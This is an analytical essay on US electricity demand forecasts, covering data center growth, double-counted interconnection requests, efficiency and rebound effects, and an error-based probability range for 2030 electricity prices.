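Every year, US utilities and grid operators send the federal government their forecasts of peak demand. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consulting firm Grid Strategies, adds them up. The combined forecast for growth over five years was 24 GW in 2022, 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. In the 1970s, by contrast, forecasts were revised down year after year. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) notes that 166 GW is about 20% of the 2025 peak. Data centers account for about 90 GW of the forecast growth, and factories for another 30 GW.

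Market analysts expect less data center growth than utilities do. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate of 65 GW by 2030, based on expected computer chip shipments, and a database listing about 60 GW of data centers due to open before 2029. They conclude that utilities are overstating data center growth by roughly 25 GW.

The table puts several forecasts on the same scale. EPRI's percentages are based on an assumed 2% annual growth in total US electricity use. The last two rows add the electricity used by new data centers, assuming they average 80% of their peak demand, to about 230 TWh for 2025.

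| Forecast | Year | Data centers' use, TWh | Yearly growth needed from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, 2024 edition | 2028 | 325–580 | 12–36% |
| IEA, 2025 | 2030 | about 430 | 13% |
| EPRI | 2030 | roughly 420–790 | 13–28% |
| Chip shipments | 2030 | roughly 690 | 25% |
| Utilities' combined forecast | 2030 | roughly 860 | 30% |

The highest forecast for 2030 is twice the lowest, a wide range for a year so close. Growth of 30% a year is possible, since AI-focused sites worldwide grew faster than that in 2025, but data centers as a whole did not. Growth at that rate would also require enough power plants to supply it.

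The forecasts for total demand are harder to believe. Utilities expect US electricity use to rise 5.7% a year, or 32% by 2030, but it has grown by about 2% a year since 2020. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* reports that in October 2026, EIA expected growth of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027. If EIA is right, use would have to grow 8.3% a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the utilities' forecast. The last decade with growth that fast was the 1950s, when households were buying their first refrigerators and televisions.

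EIA's forecasts have also changed. A month earlier, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* (Walton, 2026) reported an EIA forecast of 2% growth in each year. An edition covered by Facilities Dive had 1.3% for 2026 and 3.1% for 2027. The two-year total barely changed between these editions, from about 4.4% to 3.8%, so they disagree mostly about when new sites will open. The consulting firm ICF's forecast is between those of EIA and the utilities. ICF expects US electricity use to rise 39% by 2035, or a little over 3% a year, according to *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* (Howland, 2026).

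Part of the 32% growth in electricity use that utilities forecast appears to come from a calculation error. Together with their forecast of peak demand, it implies that new customers' average use will be 96% of their peak. Dominion's large data centers in Virginia averaged 82% in 2024, and Duke Energy plans for 80%. At 80%, the same 166 GW of added peak demand would raise electricity use by about 27%, which is still much faster growth than any since the 1960s.

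### Requests that will never be data centers

A developer that wants to build one data center may ask several utilities for power to see which can connect it first. Suppose it needs 500 MW and applies to three utilities, and each adds 250 MW to its forecast because it thinks there is an even chance that the site will go ahead. The national total then includes 750 MW for a 500 MW project, even though each utility counted only half the request. The Institute for Energy Research's *U.S. Peak Load Growth to Soar Principally Due to Data Centers* repeats a warning from Grid Strategies about this double-counting.

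Signed contracts are a better guide to future demand than requests for power. AEP, a utility with customers in several states, had requests for 190 GW in its queue in October 2025, about five times the size of its whole system. According to S&P Global (2025), customers had made financial commitments for only 24 GW by 2030, 18 GW of it for data centers. AEP bases its forecast on these commitments. The 18 GW is a fifth of the growth that all US utilities together expect from data centers, so demand is large even without the speculative requests.

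Utilities also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. They hear from the same developers and make similar guesses about how many projects will be built and how much of the requested power those projects will use. Errors in ordinary forecasts partly cancel out across dozens of utilities, but shared errors do not. Wilson and Meyer add that these facilities are too new to have much of a record, and that their technology is changing fast.

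Forecasts can also be too low. In 2022, few utilities saw the boom coming. Shortages of chips or power can also delay projects without ending them, so a forecast that is too high for 2030 may be about right for 2033.

### Efficiency and cheaper AI

Computers use far less electricity for a given task than they once did. Between 2010 and 2018, the work done by the world's data centers increased more than sixfold while their electricity use rose only about 6%, according to a 2020 study in *Science* by Eric Masanet and colleagues. Companies moved their computing from underused server rooms to large, well-run sites, and used much less electricity for cooling.

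Some of those savings can happen only once. If cooling and other overheads use as much power as the computers, eliminating them halves a site's electricity use. A modern site where overheads add only 10% can save at most 9% this way. But gains in chips and software have continued. Google reported in 2025 that the energy needed for a typical text request to its Gemini models had fallen 33-fold in a year.

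Yet Google's data centers used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. When something gets cheaper, people use more of it, and in 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal for this reason. Suppose the cost of an AI task and the electricity it needs both fall by a factor *k*, and the price elasticity of demand for AI has size *ε*. The number of tasks then rises by a factor of *k*^*ε*, and total electricity use changes by a factor of

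*k*^(*ε* − 1)

A tenfold improvement in efficiency reduces electricity use by 37% if the elasticity is 0.8, but increases it by 58% if the elasticity is 1.2. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this elasticity, and it could well differ between office assistants, video and scientific research. Demand can also grow without a change in price, because better models can do things earlier models could not.

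Counting chips may be more useful than counting tasks for forecasting AI's electricity use over a few years. Companies normally keep costly AI chips busy, and a busy chip draws roughly the same power whether each task takes a second or a minute. More efficient software therefore lowers electricity use mainly if companies respond by ordering fewer chips. Forecasters who use chip shipments don't have to guess how efficient AI will become by 2028, but they still have to guess how much companies will keep spending.

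That guess matters more in longer forecasts. In EIA's high-demand case, the number of AI servers grows exponentially until 2050, when servers alone use 818 TWh. That is 84% more than in the baseline, which puts the baseline at about 445 TWh. IEA expects US data centers, including their cooling, to use about that much in 2030, twenty years earlier.

### A range for the price in 2030

Kaack and colleagues used EIA's past errors to put ranges around its new projections, reasoning that if five-year projections have typically missed by a certain amount, the next one probably will too. They tried several versions and tested each on later outcomes that had not been used to build it. A bell curve centered on the projection, with the standard deviation of past errors, worked best for half of the 18 quantities. The scenarios that EIA published alongside its projections did much worse, with only 14%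 of actual outcomes falling between the highest and lowest.

For prices, they apply the bell curve to the logarithm, which keeps the range above zero and makes it wider on the upper side:

range = *F* × e^(± *z* × *s*)

*F* is the central forecast, *s* is the standard deviation of past errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% range or 1.28 for an 80% range. For example, the simplest central forecast is that real prices in 2030 will be the same as in 2025, which makes *F* 13.63 cents per kWh for the average customer. For projections five years ahead, *s* is 0.119, so the top of the 95% range is 13.63 × e^(1.96 × 0.119), or 17.2 cents per kWh.

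| Chance that the range contains the 2030 price | All customers, 2025 cents per kWh | Households, 2025 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.6–14.8 | 16.0–18.7 |
| 80% | 11.7–15.9 | 14.9–20.1 |
| 95% | 10.8–17.2 | 13.7–21.8 |

On these figures, the real price has about a one in five chance of being more than 10% higher in 2030 than in 2025, and about a 6% chance of being more than 20% higher. The ranges in the household column are based on the errors for the average price, so they are probably a little too narrow.

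Anyone who expects data centers to raise prices can raise the central forecast. In most of the national simulations, the increase is 0.1 to 1.4 cents. Adding 0.7 cents to the average price shifts the 95% range to 11.3–18.1 cents and raises the chance of a real increase of more than 10% from about 21% to 35%. This assumes that nothing else changes the central forecast, though cheaper gas or slower spending on the grid easily could.

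A serious weakness of the range is that it is based on EIA's errors from 1994 to 2021, when demand grew slowly and real electricity prices changed little. Those 28 years contain fewer than six separate five-year periods. Kaack and colleagues found that electricity price projections were too high for several years in a row and then too low for several years, so the dozens of projections amount to far fewer independent tests.

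Applying the method to 1970 gives a rough check. For projections twelve years ahead, *s* is 0.127. Starting from "no change", the formula gives about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a real increase as large as the 57% that customers saw by 1982. That probability is too low for something that happened within living memory. With demand rising again and turbines scarce, it seems wise to increase *s* by 50%. That figure is a judgment, and it widens the 95% range for all customers to about 9.6–19.4 cents.

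For 2035, the published errors give a 95% range of 10.4 to 17.8 cents, hardly wider than for 2030. This may be partly because real electricity prices tend to return toward earlier levels after a few years. But the errors in EIA's table also shrink beyond ten years, because fewer old projections can be tested at that distance and those come from editions that did well, not because the agency forecasts prices 15 years ahead better than five.

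Even the narrower range for 2030 extends about 3 cents on either side of its center, while most estimates of data centers' effect on prices are below 1.5 cents. Real prices could therefore fall by 2030 even if data centers make them higher than they would otherwise have been.
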